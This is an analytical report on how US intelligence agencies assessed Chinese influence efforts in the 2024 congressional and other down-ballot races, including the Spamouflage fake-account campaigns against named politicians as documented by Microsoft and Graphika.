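# US intelligence assessments of Chinese influence in the 2024 down-ballot races

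## The Foreign Malign Influence Center and earlier findings on China

Between July and October 2024, US intelligence agencies said publicly that China was trying to influence some down-ballot races but not the presidential election. They judged that Beijing was working against candidates it saw as threats to what it calls its "core interests", matters on which it says it will not compromise, above all Taiwan.

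Down-ballot races are those below the presidential contest, including races for seats in Congress, state offices such as governor, and local posts. Chinese officials denied trying to interfere in the election, as did officials in Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to Fortune (2024). By then, US analysts had been arguing about China for four years, partly over the evidence and partly over what counts as influencing an election.

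### The center and its vocabulary

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the agencies of the US intelligence community (IC), including the CIA and the National Security Agency. In 2024, its Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC) covered foreign influence efforts. Congress provided for the center in the annual defense authorization act of December 2019 because lawmakers wanted one office to combine what separate agencies knew about influence efforts by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. ODNI opened the center in September 2022, and Jessica Brandt, a former Brookings Institution researcher, directed it in 2024.

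ODNI's public web page *Election Security* defines foreign malign influence as "subversive, undeclared, coercive, or criminal" activity that foreign governments, non-state actors or their proxies use to shift another nation's attitudes or behavior. The center was one of several federal offices working on the problem. The Atlantic Council's *China's Weaponization of the Global Information Environment* (2024) credited these offices with raising awareness but judged the overall effort against Chinese influence fragmented.

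The center also housed the Election Threats Executive, the official who led and coordinated the agencies' election work. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in May 2024 that when the agencies collect intelligence on a foreign operation aimed at an election, a notification process ensures that the government warns its targets. Most of those warnings stay private, so a candidate could learn of a Chinese effort that voters never heard about. The mandate also includes going public when officials think exposure would weaken the operation (Haines, 2024, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*).

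The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a joint assessment by several agencies, defines election influence as overt or covert foreign efforts intended to affect an election directly or indirectly, including its candidates, parties, voters and political processes. Election interference is the subset of these efforts that targets how an election is run, including voter registration, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results. In 2020, Iranian operatives posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, sent threatening emails to Democratic voters. The emails were election influence, but altering the vote count would have been interference.

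Whether an activity counts as election influence depends largely on intent. The National Intelligence Council's *Other Countries' Activities During the 2022 Election Cycle* (2023), a companion memorandum to its study of that election, describes some governments that had spoken publicly in favor of US candidates or urged voters to oppose others. The analysts did not classify this as election influence, because they lacked indications that those governments explicitly meant to influence the elections. US intelligence can therefore classify similar actions by two governments differently, depending on what it knows about their motives. This makes the test awkward to apply to China, whose leadership is hard to spy on.

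The agencies also use ordinary words in a technical way. "We assess" introduces an analytic judgement, which may rest on fragmentary information and reasoning as well as direct evidence. ODNI's standards for analytic writing define "probably" and "likely" as a 55 to 80 percent chance, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. "Probably" therefore expresses uncertainty, even when the agencies don't disclose their evidence.

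Confidence is rated separately from likelihood and describes how well a judgement is supported. High confidence generally means good reporting from multiple sources, sound argument and few gaps. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. Analysts can therefore judge something likely but have low confidence in that judgement. In the 2020 assessment, for example, they judged with low confidence that foreign cybercriminals "probably" had not worked for any state in disrupting election preparations. The assessment also states that even high confidence does not make a judgement a fact.

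### The dispute over 2020

ODNI released the declassified assessment of the 2020 election on March 16, 2021 (ODNI, 2021). The president and congressional leaders had received the classified version on January 7. Both versions contained the same analytic judgements, but the public one left out the full supporting information and the specific intelligence reports.

The majority judged, with high confidence, that China had considered but not deployed influence efforts intended to change the outcome of the presidential election. They also judged that it had deployed no interference efforts. They reasoned that Beijing wanted stable relations with Washington and did not value either candidate's victory enough to risk the damage of being caught meddling. Chinese leaders probably expected Donald Trump to press for further economic decoupling in a second term, while alienating US partners in ways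 that could help China. They probably expected Joe Biden to be more predictable at first but better at building an alliance against them. Economic pressure and lobbying, which Beijing already used, would probably be enough with either man.

The National Intelligence Council cited some observable behavior in support of this. Chinese state media criticized the Trump administration's policies at a consistent level as the vote approached and gave the election itself limited coverage. The agencies did not find that China was funding candidates or parties. China probably kept collecting information on voters, candidates and their staffs, as it had in every election cycle since at least 2008, but the analysts interpreted this as an attempt to predict results and shape later policy. The majority's main finding concerned the presidency, and it offered no separate judgement about China on congressional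 races.

The National Intelligence Officer for Cyber, who leads the council's work on that subject, dissented and assessed that China had taken at least some steps to undermine Trump's chances, mainly through social media, official statements and state media. The officer agreed with the majority that Beijing cared most about countering anti-China policies and that no information suggested it had tried to interfere with election processes. But the officer believed some of Beijing's messaging was meant at least indirectly to affect candidates and voter preferences, and therefore met the assessment's own definition of influence. The officer also gave more weight than the majority to signs that Beijing wanted Trump to lose and had increased its efforts over the summer of 2020. The officer had moderate confidence in the dissenting view, one level below the majority's confidence in its own.

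The majority and the dissenter both saw hostile Chinese messaging and a government worried about blowback. The majority took that caution as a reason Beijing had held back, whereas the dissenter thought Beijing had deliberately kept its efforts below the level that would provoke a response. Public evidence cannot settle which reading is right because the declassified text omits the intelligence that each side found persuasive.

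The agencies' analytic process was already under review. Barry Zulauf, the intelligence community's analytic ombudsman, was responsible for looking into what his paper *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* calls "real or perceived violations" of the legal standards for analysis. In a January 6 report from his office at ODNI (2021), he answered questions from the Senate Intelligence Committee about political pressure on election intelligence. He traced much of the trouble to definitions. The National Intelligence Council had published a lexicon for Russian influence efforts in 2017, but no equivalent existed for China, and the analysts covering the two countries applied "influence", "interference" and the confidence levels differently. Policymakers noticed that activities they considered similar in their potential effects were labeled differently.

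Zulauf also found that China analysts appeared hesitant to call Chinese actions undue influence or interference. They seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they tended to disagree with the Trump administration's policies and did not want their intelligence to support those policies. He wrote that this would violate the standard that analysis be independent of political considerations.

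Zulauf also found that John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, had insisted on adding material about China to an August 2020 assessment, knowing that analysts disagreed. The analysts regarded the published version as an outrageous misrepresentation of their work. CIA managers had also pressed officers to withdraw support from an October memorandum presenting the alternative view on China. Zulauf concluded that there had been "politicization from above and below".

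Zulauf examined how the agencies drafted, edited and coordinated their analysis, not whether China had tried to influence the election. A separate check of finished products from January to October 2020 against the usual standards found no evidence of lost objectivity. He attributed the differences in volume and confidence between reporting on China and reporting on Russia to different habits of collection and interpretation, and called them unintentional. Ratcliffe went further in a memorandum of January 7, alleging "undue pressure" on the analysts who held the alternative view, as The Washington Times (2021) reported, though he was himself a party to the dispute. The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the second Trump administration declassified more of the 2020 record.

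### The 2022 midterms

The closest precedent for the 2024 judgement is an advisory that federal officials sent to state and local governments in mid-September 2022, which AP disclosed in *US warns about foreign efforts to sway American voters*. The officials wrote that China was probably seeking to influence select midterm races to "hinder candidates perceived to be particularly adversarial to Beijing", and that Beijing saw less risk in meddling in midterms than in a presidential contest. A senior FBI official said at a briefing that October that China's efforts were aimed more at policy views, including at state and local level, than at election results, although it had focused on a "subset of candidates" it considered opposed to its interests.

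The advisory listed no targeted races or states, but it cited one criminal case. In March 2022 the Justice Department had charged Chinese operatives with plotting to undermine a congressional candidate in New York, a dissident who had been a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The charges were allegations, and Beijing had reason to dislike the candidate long before he ran for office. Still, the case gave the public a specific candidate and alleged plot, which the intelligence documents rarely do.

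The full assessment of the midterms followed in classified form within 45 days of the vote, and ODNI (2023) released a redacted version on December 18, 2023. The agencies now had high confidence that Beijing had "tacitly approved" efforts to influence a handful of races involving members of both parties, Lillis reported for CNN in *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle in 2022 US congressional elections*. Tacit approval means only that leaders allowed the activity, not that they ordered it. The agencies knew of no foreign leader who had ordered a comprehensive, whole-of-government campaign like Russia's in 2016.

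US intelligence agencies traced China's attempts to influence the 2022 midterms to broad directives that Chinese Communist Party leaders had issued since 2020 to intensify efforts to influence US policy and public opinion. The leaders repeatedly told officials to focus on Congress, which they were convinced was "a locus of anti-China activity". According to the assessment, as quoted in NTD's *China Tried to Shape the Outcome of 2022 Midterm Elections*, Beijing in 2021 identified specific members of Congress to punish for anti-China views and others to reward for perceived support. Chinese officials expected Congress to stay adversarial whichever party controlled it, so they chose individual members with little regard for party.

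Those directives gave Chinese operatives more freedom than they had in 2020. According to CBS News' *China showed "greater willingness" to influence U.S. midterm elections in 2022*, the agencies thought this was probably because officials in Beijing believed they were under less scrutiny during midterms and did not expect the Biden administration to retaliate as severely as they had feared in 2020. Beijing also "almost certainly" saw the midterms as a chance to portray American democracy as chaotic and unrepresentative, and often directed its messaging at divisions over abortion and gun control. However, the agencies thought China still put more effort into helping or hurting a small number of candidates.

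The public version gives few details of what China did. The Washington Times (2023) quoted the finding that Chinese intelligence services, diplomats and online operatives had worked to undermine or promote specific candidates from both major parties. In one case, they used fake accounts to covertly denigrate a US senator whom the agencies did not publicly name. State-linked hackers had also scanned more than 100 web domains belonging to state and national parties, though analysts saw no sign that China had tried to hack election infrastructure. From about August 2022, English-language messaging on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, focused more on US politicians and domestic issues.

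Outsiders cannot check the central claim because the public text does not identify the races and substantial parts of it are redacted. The assessment also does not cover whether the foreign campaigns affected the results. The text does show that the 2020 and 2022 findings are compatible. The 2020 finding concerned efforts to change who became president, while the 2022 finding concerned a few seats in Congress, where Chinese officials thought they had less to fear. Some of the apparent change in China's behavior may therefore come from comparing different kinds of contest. Still, the agencies saw a real shift and reported a "greater willingness" by China to conduct election influence than in past cycles.

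### Expectations in early 2024

In the annual threat assessment, which ODNI published on March 11, 2024, the agencies wrote that China "may attempt to influence the U.S. elections in 2024 at some level", MeriTalk reported. They said its motives were to sideline its critics and magnify divisions in American society. They used stronger language for Russia, writing in the same document that it "probably will" try to affect the elections. Radio Free Asia (2024) presented the passage on China as a warning about the presidential race, but the agencies had referred to US elections generally, which could include congressional, state and local races.

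The agencies also thought China's operatives had become more capable of covert influence and were experimenting with generative AI. They warned that even if Beijing set limits, people it did not directly supervise might attempt election influence that they believed served its goals. That possibility makes it harder to infer from a fake account that China's leaders approved the activity.

Haines was more specific before the Senate committee on May 15, testifying that Beijing was growing more confident in its ability to influence elections around the world but still worried about the consequences of exposure. She said the agencies had no information so far suggesting China would take a more active part in the 2024 presidential election than it had in 2020. But China was continuing to promote politicians "at all levels" who took favorable positions on issues it cared about. She did not mention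 any Chinese effort to defeat particular candidates that year.

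## The 2024 election updates, July to October

Eight weeks after that testimony, ODNI began a series of public updates on foreign threats to the election. *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines* (Haines, 2024) announced the first on July 9 and dealt mostly with Iran. Five more followed before the vote, and officials briefed reporters anonymously around each release. The written updates were a page or two long and usually included a few sentences on China, so small changes in wording matter. Some of the most specific claims about China came only from the briefings.

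| Date | Presidential race | Down-ballot races | China's use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 (briefing) | Not currently planning to influence the outcome | Agencies watching for a repeat of 2022 | Likely used before Taiwan's January election |
| July 29 | "Probably does not plan" to influence the outcome | Agencies monitoring a possible effort against some candidates | Not covered |
| September 6 | "Still not attempting" to influence it | Agencies aware of actual attempts | Not covered |
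| September 23 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Used to spread division, not in operations aimed at election outcomes |
| October 7 | "Not seeking to influence" it | Seeking to influence congressional races, regardless of party | Not covered |
| October 21 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing specific to China |

### July: watching for a repeat of 2022

At the first briefing, an official said China was not currently planning to influence the outcome of the presidential race (Landay and Goudsward, *US intelligence official indicates Russia prefers Trump as election victor*, Reuters, 2024). An official also said the agencies were watching whether China "might seek to influence select down-ballot races" as it had in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2024). China was also trying to collect more data from US social media platforms, probably to understand public opinion and eventually manipulate it.

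One official said China would be interested in contests "down to the state and potentially local level", according to Fox News. The official said the agencies were watching for Chinese activity in those races rather than "actively seeing it as we did in the 2022 cycle".

On July 29, the agencies wrote in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) that China "probably does not plan to influence the outcome" of the presidential election. On ODNI's scale, "probably" leaves at least a one in five chance of being wrong. The agencies were also monitoring the possibility that "actors linked to Beijing" would denigrate down-ballot candidates whom Beijing saw as threats to its core interests. "Actors linked to Beijing" is a looser term than "China" and could cover people whom the leadership did not direct.

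The update also disclosed that Chinese government entities had worked with a China-based technology company to improve their covert online operations, aiming to produce content more efficiently and make it connect better with local audiences. ODNI did not name the company, say whether its help involved AI, or tie the work to any American race. *Russia is relying on unwitting Americans to spread election disinformation*, an AP report on that day's briefing carried by ABC News, described China as proceeding cautiously and said it might target congressional or other down-ballot candidates who had voiced strong opinions on China.

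### September: from a possibility to actual attempts

By September 6, the agencies were reporting in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) that they were "aware of PRC [People's Republic of China] attempts to influence U.S ...". The attempts focused on candidates whom Beijing considered particularly threatening to "core PRC security interests".

In July, the agencies assessed that China "probably does not plan" to influence the presidential race, and in September they said it was "still not attempting" to do so. The September wording sounds firmer because it drops "probably", but it also describes China's conduct so far rather than its plans.

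The phrase "aware of" suggests that the agencies had direct reporting on the down-ballot attempts, but they gave no likelihood or confidence level, so it is hard to tell how sure they were. They did not say how many races were involved, what China had done or when it had started. The change since July could therefore reflect new Chinese activity or new intelligence about older activity. VOA's *US adversaries step up efforts to influence results of next election* (2024) reported signs that China was "accelerating" its efforts, which makes new activity more likely, but the written update does not mention any acceleration.

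The September text also covers China's long-running practice of cultivating officials and organizations in American states and localities. The agencies did not call this election influence, which aims to change who gets elected, though the update mentions both in the same paragraph. It also says that some countries were considering activities that at least "test the boundaries of election influence", such as lobbying politicians to win their favor in case they were elected. Officials declined to name those countries but noted that they had cited some, such as Cuba, in the past, according to The Record's *In latest check-in, spy agencies describe 'ramp up' in election influence* (2024).

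Chinese operatives were running what the agencies called small-scale social media efforts. They posted about divisive subjects, including protests over the Israel-Gaza conflict, and promoted negative stories about both parties. The agencies had seen no foreign actor trying to interfere in the conduct of the election. All the key foreign actors had tried to compromise political entities through cyber espionage, but the agencies cautioned that such spying does not necessarily mean a country wants to disrupt the vote.

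Six days later, Justice Department official Matthew Olsen narrowed the claim about China, saying in a speech that it was focusing on "congressional races in particular". National Review's *Top DOJ Official Warns That China Seeks to Influence Congressional Races* noted that those words were missing from the prepared text, *Assistant Attorney General Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks at Columbia Law School* (Olsen, 2024), which repeated the September 6 judgement. As an example of Chinese relationship-building in the states, Olsen cited new charges against a former senior New York state employee accused of acting as an undisclosed Chinese agent. ODNI did not single out Congress in writing for almost another month.

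### The judgement on AI

The September 23 update, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), was about generative AI. The agencies judged that China was using it to shape global views of China and amplify divisive American issues, "but not for any specific operations targeting U.S. election outcomes". Pro-China operators had used AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures to sow division over drug use, immigration and abortion.

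Russia had generated the most AI content about the election, using text, images, audio and video, as part of its effort to boost Trump and denigrate Vice President Kamala Harris. Iran had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish, including some about the presidential candidates.

The judgement on China depends on the purpose of an operation. A fake American account with an AI-generated face that posts about abortion would not count as targeting an election outcome, but it presumably would if its operators used it against a congressional candidate. The agencies said their view of China's activities had not changed since September 6, so they still believed China was trying to influence down-ballot races. Either those attempts did not use AI or the agencies had not detected it.

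Officials tended to use the more cautious version with reporters. Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024) reports that they had not identified any AI-powered operations aimed at the outcome of US voting. That describes what analysts had found, whereas the written sentence flatly states what China was doing.

The agencies saw AI as "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", in one official's words. To pose a greater risk, foreign actors would have to get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools undetected, build sophisticated models of their own, and get the material to the right audience. Officials had already said in July that China was likely responsible for dozens of videos in which AI-generated newscasters read from a book of supposed scandals about Taiwan's former president, The Washington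 Times reported.

### October: Congress, Taiwan and the unclear status of state races

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), released on October 7, contained the fullest public statement about China's targets. The agencies wrote that China was "seeking to influence congressional races" involving candidates it perceived as threats to its core interests, "especially in relation to Taiwan". It was doing so "regardless of party affiliation". The updates of July 29, September 6 and September 23 had not mentioned Taiwan.

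The agencies also said their assessments of China's activities and goals had not changed since earlier updates. If so, they were disclosing more of a judgement they had already made, and "down-ballot" in September may have referred mainly to congressional races. Olsen's unscripted remark on September 12 fits that reading.

The intelligence agencies' view of Chinese influence in state and local races is less clear. The October update says that "some foreign actors" were supporting or denigrating candidates in congressional, state and local races, but its sentence on China mentions only congressional races. At the briefing, however, an official said that foreign actors, "particularly Russia, China and Cuba", were supporting or denigrating candidates in "congressional, state and local races", as quoted by The Washington Times (2024).

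That could mean that each of the three countries was active at all three levels, or that together they covered all three. Speaking specifically about China, the same official again mentioned only Congress. *Intelligence officials say US adversaries are targeting congressional races with disinformation*, an AP report on ABC News, said that foreign adversaries had targeted some statewide offices and state legislative campaigns, but did not specify which adversary had targeted which.

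Other coverage was more definite. The VOA report *US warns voters of disinformation deluge* (Seldin, 2024) said China was trying to persuade voters to reject state and local candidates, and that Russia and Cuba had joined it in targeting congressional, state and local races. The written updates do not support that sequence. On July 29, the agencies said Russia was trying to influence congressional outcomes, while they were still only monitoring the possibility of a Chinese effort. Chinese targeting of congressional races is well supported as an official judgement, but the claim that China also targeted state or local candidates is based on one ambiguous spoken sentence and press accounts of the briefing.

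The briefing also included the only official figure for the scale of China's effort. Officials said China had targeted "tens of races" and was "denigrating particular candidates with a range of social media and other online influence activities", according to The Cipher Brief (2024). China had used online influencers as well as social media accounts, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal (2024). "Tens" could mean 20 or 90, though it suggests more than the "handful" of races in 2022. The figure does not appear in the written update.

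The only Chinese methods the agencies described in these races were attacks on candidates. In 2022 they had found that China was promoting some candidates and undermining others. The 2024 updates report no Chinese effort to help a particular candidate, although a general statement on October 7 about foreign actors "supporting or denigrating" candidates could include one.

Officials would not identify the races, though Microsoft later named some of the candidates. The officials also said they did not assess the effect of foreign activity on voters. They disclosed that private warnings to the targets of foreign operations had roughly tripled since the previous election cycle, ABC News reported. That count covered every foreign country, so China's share is unknown.

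The last update, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (October 21, 2024), added nothing about down-ballot races. The agencies expected China and Iran to be "opportunistic" after the vote, quickly adapting their messages to events. They reported new intelligence on Russia, including on fabricated claims about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, but none on China.

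### Why Beijing stayed out of the presidential race

Officials' most common explanation was that neither candidate was better for China. In July, one official said Beijing saw "little gain in choosing between two parties", both of which it perceived as trying to contain it, according to VOA's *Russian election meddlers hurting Biden, helping Trump, US intelligence warns* (2024). Biden left the race later that month, and in September officials told reporters that Beijing also saw little difference between Trump and Harris. Defense One's *Adversaries will aim to ‘stoke societal unrest’ after Election Day, officials warn* (2024) gave much the same reason in late October.

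At the July 29 briefing, officials also said Beijing would probably stay out because it feared that meddling would damage an already tenuous relationship with Washington, according to CBS News' *Iran trying to undercut Trump campaign and Russia doing opposite*.

The same caution appears in a memorandum of October 8 by the National Intelligence Council (2024). According to *Intelligence Briefing Outlines Foreign Influence Threats to U.S. Elections* (Manes, 2024), Haines declassified it on October 16, and officials released a partly redacted version on October 22. The council assessed that China wanted to denigrate American democracy "without fueling the perception that it seeks to influence or interfere" in the presidential election. It added that China "may be more willing to meddle in certain Congressional races".

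The first of those sentences describes how China wanted to be seen. A government that wants to avoid the appearance of meddling might not meddle at all, or it might meddle and try to hide it. The majority and the dissenter split over almost the same point in 2020. The 2024 updates say China was not trying to influence the presidential race, which is in line with the majority's view, but the memorandum's wording would fit either view.

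The second sentence seems weaker than the update published a day earlier, in which China was already "seeking to influence" congressional races. This is probably because the council was mostly forecasting. It was asked about the period between the close of polls and Inauguration Day, according to the scope note reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Foreign Threats to Elections* (2024). The word "meddle" also makes the two statements harder to compare, because the agencies don't define it and it could mean either influence or interference.

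Indifference between the candidates and fear of retaliation both explain Beijing's restraint in the presidential race. If Beijing stayed out because it was indifferent, it might get involved in a later election once it had a favorite, whereas fear of retaliation might keep it out even if it strongly preferred one candidate. The agencies did not say publicly which reason mattered more.

The September update offers another reason for China's interest in down-ballot races. Beijing saw Washington as largely opposed to China, and this "likely informs" its greater interest in some non-presidential contests. The Record described the focus as a way to counter lower-level policymakers with an anti-Beijing bias. Beijing's view of Washington explains the courting of state and local officials better than it explains attacks on congressional candidates, who, if elected, would join the hostile Washington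 that Beijing was supposedly trying to bypass.

In October, the agencies gave the candidates' positions on Taiwan as China's motive in the congressional races, which is the more convincing explanation. Liu Pengyu, the Chinese Embassy's spokesperson, denied any interference. Liu told VOA, in an email quoted by Seldin, that some members of Congress held "wrong positions on the Taiwan question", but that this did not mean China had interfered in their elections.

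## Spamouflage, its invented Americans and the candidates it attacked

ODNI did not name the candidates it thought China was working against. Microsoft named four in October 2024, after tracing attacks on them to Spamouflage, a large network of fake social media accounts. Microsoft calls the network Taizi Flood, and others call it Dragonbridge. Outside researchers have tracked it since 2019, when it was targeting pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong. The researchers' work is the best public check on what US officials said in 2024, though it covers only activity that leaves traces online.

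### How the network works and who runs it

Spamouflage relies on volume. Its operators run accounts on more than 40 online platforms, according to *The #Americans* (2024), a study by Graphika, a New York company that tracks online networks. Most of the accounts have generic, thinly developed identities. Some post videos and cartoons that praise China or criticize the West, and others reshare them. This makes the posts look popular, but often hardly anyone outside the network sees them.

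Spamouflage focused more on American politics over time. In 2020 its operators often criticized the US political system but rarely mentioned elections. Before the 2022 midterms they attacked both parties and their leaders. From mid-2023 they increasingly attacked presidential candidates, questioned whether US elections were legitimate, and posed as American voters.

Graphika attributes the network with high confidence to actors linked to the Chinese state, based on public evidence and assessments shared by industry partners. Meta was more specific in August 2023, tying the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) links it to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, but does not give its evidence.

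OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) later provided stronger evidence of police involvement. OpenAI had banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who was using ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. One status report described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had linked a site with the same distinctive name to Spamouflage in 2024. According to another status report, in the user's province alone, 300 operators were working on influence operations.

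An official writing for superiors has reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI could not confirm all of these claims. But its investigators matched several to real posts, including some with a rare hashtag attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The case supports the attribution to Chinese police, but it does not show who chose American candidates as targets or whether leaders in Beijing approved.

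### Invented Americans

In September 2024, Graphika described 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok whose operators posed as US citizens or as US-focused activists for peace, human rights or accurate information. It also described a fake conservative news outlet with accounts on several platforms. The accounts displayed American flags and soldiers. Their operators repeatedly used the hashtag #American and posted about homelessness, guns, drug abuse, racial inequality and the Israel-Hamas war.

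Some operators invented elaborate details for their personas. One, posing as an antiwar activist, explained a three-week silence by claiming a "depression relapse" and a doctor's advice to go out and relax. Their English was often less convincing, with profile lines such as "is the present America still our America?"

The fake news outlet began as a persona called Harlan. He was originally "Warrior Harlan" on X, a military veteran in New York who disliked Biden and supported Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. In late 2023 the operators turned him into a 29-year-old Trump supporter with the screen name "Biden Hamas". He later became a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida, posting as "Harlan Report".

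The operators also deleted old posts, including a cartoon attacking Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist and one of the network's most frequent targets. Before adopting a news logo, they gave Harlan a profile picture that was probably AI-generated. Graphika had already seen the same face in a Spamouflage video attacking Biden. The cartoon and the face linked Harlan to the network despite his new biographies.

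Harlan Report's videos were short clips of real American news footage with a caption across the top. One TikTok video mocking Biden, posted in July 2024, had 1.5 million views by the time Graphika published its study. That is a large audience for Spamouflage, but the view count does not show how many viewers were American voters or whether the video changed anyone's mind.

Graphika linked the other accounts to Spamouflage mainly because they reshared one another's posts, coordinated with Spamouflage accounts on other platforms, and spread cartoons and videos that several research groups had independently traced to the network. Many of the accounts' profiles had stock photographs or contradictory details.

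The operators also made mistakes. An account posing as a journalism student in America posted the Chinese words for a utility bill, then deleted them. The antiwar activist's account shared a link, with an automatic Chinese caption, to an X community called "NO WAR", where 11 of the 25 members were from Graphika's set of 15 accounts. A real American might well post in Chinese, so the language alone is weak evidence, but the combination of signs is much harder to explain innocently.

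Graphika was more cautious about linking Spamouflage to "Abby News", a TikTok account that first presented itself as an American "pure patriotic girl". It and Harlan Report sometimes posted nearly the same videos within hours of each other, but Graphika could not say with high confidence that the account belonged to Spamouflage.

Apart from Harlan Report, the accounts drew little attention from real users discussing the election. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had documented four similar personas, all fake MAGA supporters, in April 2024. That September, VOA (2024) and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, identified 10 Spamouflage accounts on X posing as Trump supporters. One of them, "Noah R. Smith", had a biography copied from a real user and a cover photo with Chinese watermarks.

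### The politicians Microsoft named

Microsoft's report of October 23, 2024 provides more direct evidence on down-ballot races than Graphika's findings, because none of Graphika's personas was mainly an attack on a congressional candidate. Microsoft found that Spamouflage operators had started campaigns against several Republican politicians in July and increased them in September. It noted that the candidates had all publicly denounced China, which it thought made them attractive targets.

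At least one Spamouflage account targeted Barry Moore, a congressman from Alabama. Its posts criticized his support for Israel, often in antisemitic language, and other accounts in the network amplified them. Some real users engaged with the posts, though Microsoft did not say how many.

Microsoft wrongly placed Moore's race in Alabama's 2nd District. He represented the 2nd District at the time but ran in the 1st after a federal court redrew the map, according to Associated Press' *AP Race Call* (2024). The mistake has no bearing on who ran the accounts, but anyone using Microsoft's report to look up the result would find the wrong race.

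About two dozen accounts accused Senator Marco Rubio of Florida of corruption and tied him to criticisms of the Harris campaign. Chinese operators had attacked him on and off since before the 2022 midterms. Rubio was not up for re-election in 2024 (Microsoft, 2024), but the attacks could still have damaged his reputation or affected a later campaign.

The clearest attempt to influence a race was in Tennessee. In late September, the operators began criticizing Senator Marsha Blackburn, a longtime critic of China who was seeking re-election. By early October they were also promoting her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson. They tagged politicians, celebrities and news outlets to get attention, but the operation had received "virtually no authentic engagement" when Microsoft published its report.

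In mid-October, a few accounts began accusing Representative Michael McCaul of Texas of "abusing power for personal gain". Posts on other websites accused him of insider trading and mentioned that he chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. China had sanctioned McCaul in April 2023 after he led a delegation to Taiwan. Microsoft gave no engagement figures for the attacks on him or Rubio.

Moore, Blackburn and McCaul all won comfortably in November. Moore beat Democrat Tom Holmes by 258,619 votes to 70,929, according to the House Clerk's *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (2025).

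These results cannot measure the effect of the attacks. Moore's district was so Republican that Trump would have carried it by about 50 points in 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *Alabama's 1st Congressional District election, 2024*. The Republican share fell from 83.6 percent in 2022 to 78.4 percent in 2024, but the district's boundaries had changed in between. Moore's only close contest was the March primary, which he won with 51.7 percent. According to Microsoft, the influence campaigns started four months later. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to know which voters saw the posts and how they would have voted otherwise.

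The margins suggest that the operators probably chose these targets to punish politicians for their views on China, as US agencies had said of Beijing's approach in 2022. A government trying to change the makeup of Congress would do better to concentrate on close races.

### How the findings compare with the official judgement

Between July and September, ODNI went from watching for attacks on down-ballot candidates to reporting actual attempts. The campaigns Microsoft found began and grew over the same months, so the change in ODNI's wording probably reflected new Chinese activity and not just new intelligence about old activity. But the campaigns against Blackburn and McCaul began after the September 6 update, so the agencies must have been referring to other attempts.

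All four politicians Microsoft named were Republicans, whereas ODNI said China was choosing targets "regardless of party affiliation". The two are compatible, since choosing targets without regard to party need not produce equal numbers from each. Microsoft named politicians in only three active races, while officials spoke of "tens of races", so most of the targets are still unknown. They could include Democrats, but Microsoft's report gives no example.

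The official explanation about Taiwan fits McCaul's record best, because Beijing had already punished him for going there. It fits Moore's least, since the posts about him were about Israel. Operators might attack a critic of China on whatever subject they think will hurt him, but the Moore posts could also have been part of the network's general effort to inflame arguments over Israel.

Promoting Johnson went beyond the attacks on candidates that ODNI described, but it is consistent with the agencies' assessment because it was another way to oppose Blackburn.

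Graphika's findings are harder to reconcile with ODNI's statement that China was not trying to influence the presidential race. The personas attacked Biden, Trump and later Harris, and at least one operator, posing as a voter, vowed not to vote for Biden. The Harlan Report persona mostly supported Trump and, taken alone, looks like an attempt to influence the presidential election.

Across the wider set of accounts, most of the criticism was aimed at Biden, but some posts attacked Trump and the Republicans. Graphika's analysts therefore concluded that the operators wanted to disparage American politicians generally and had no preferred candidate. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab likewise judged, in *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024), that China mainly wanted to sow disorder. They noted that some of the fake Trump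 supporters had spread claims that the election would be "stolen".

The agencies seem to have seen similar activity, since ODNI had also reported negative stories about both parties. The disagreement is about whether covertly attacking presidential candidates counts as trying to influence their race when the attacker favors neither. ODNI's answer depends on a narrow reading of intent. The officer who dissented from the 2020 assessment would probably have been readier to count such attacks, as would most readers who saw a fake American account say it would not vote for Biden.

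ODNI's judgement that China was not using AI for operations aimed at US election outcomes is similarly hard to verify. Microsoft mentions no AI use in the campaigns against the four Republicans, although its report discusses Russian AI fakes in some detail. This is consistent with ODNI's judgement but only weak evidence for it, because AI-written text is hard to recognize in short posts.

Graphika, however, judged that some of the material attacking the presidential candidates was almost certainly AI-generated. This is compatible with ODNI's judgement only if the attacks were meant to cause general division. The official statements on AI and on the presidential race therefore rest on the same assumption about what the operators wanted, which the public evidence cannot confirm.

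### AI-made personas since 2024

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicized internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyzes public opinion for Chinese businesses and the government. They later released an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

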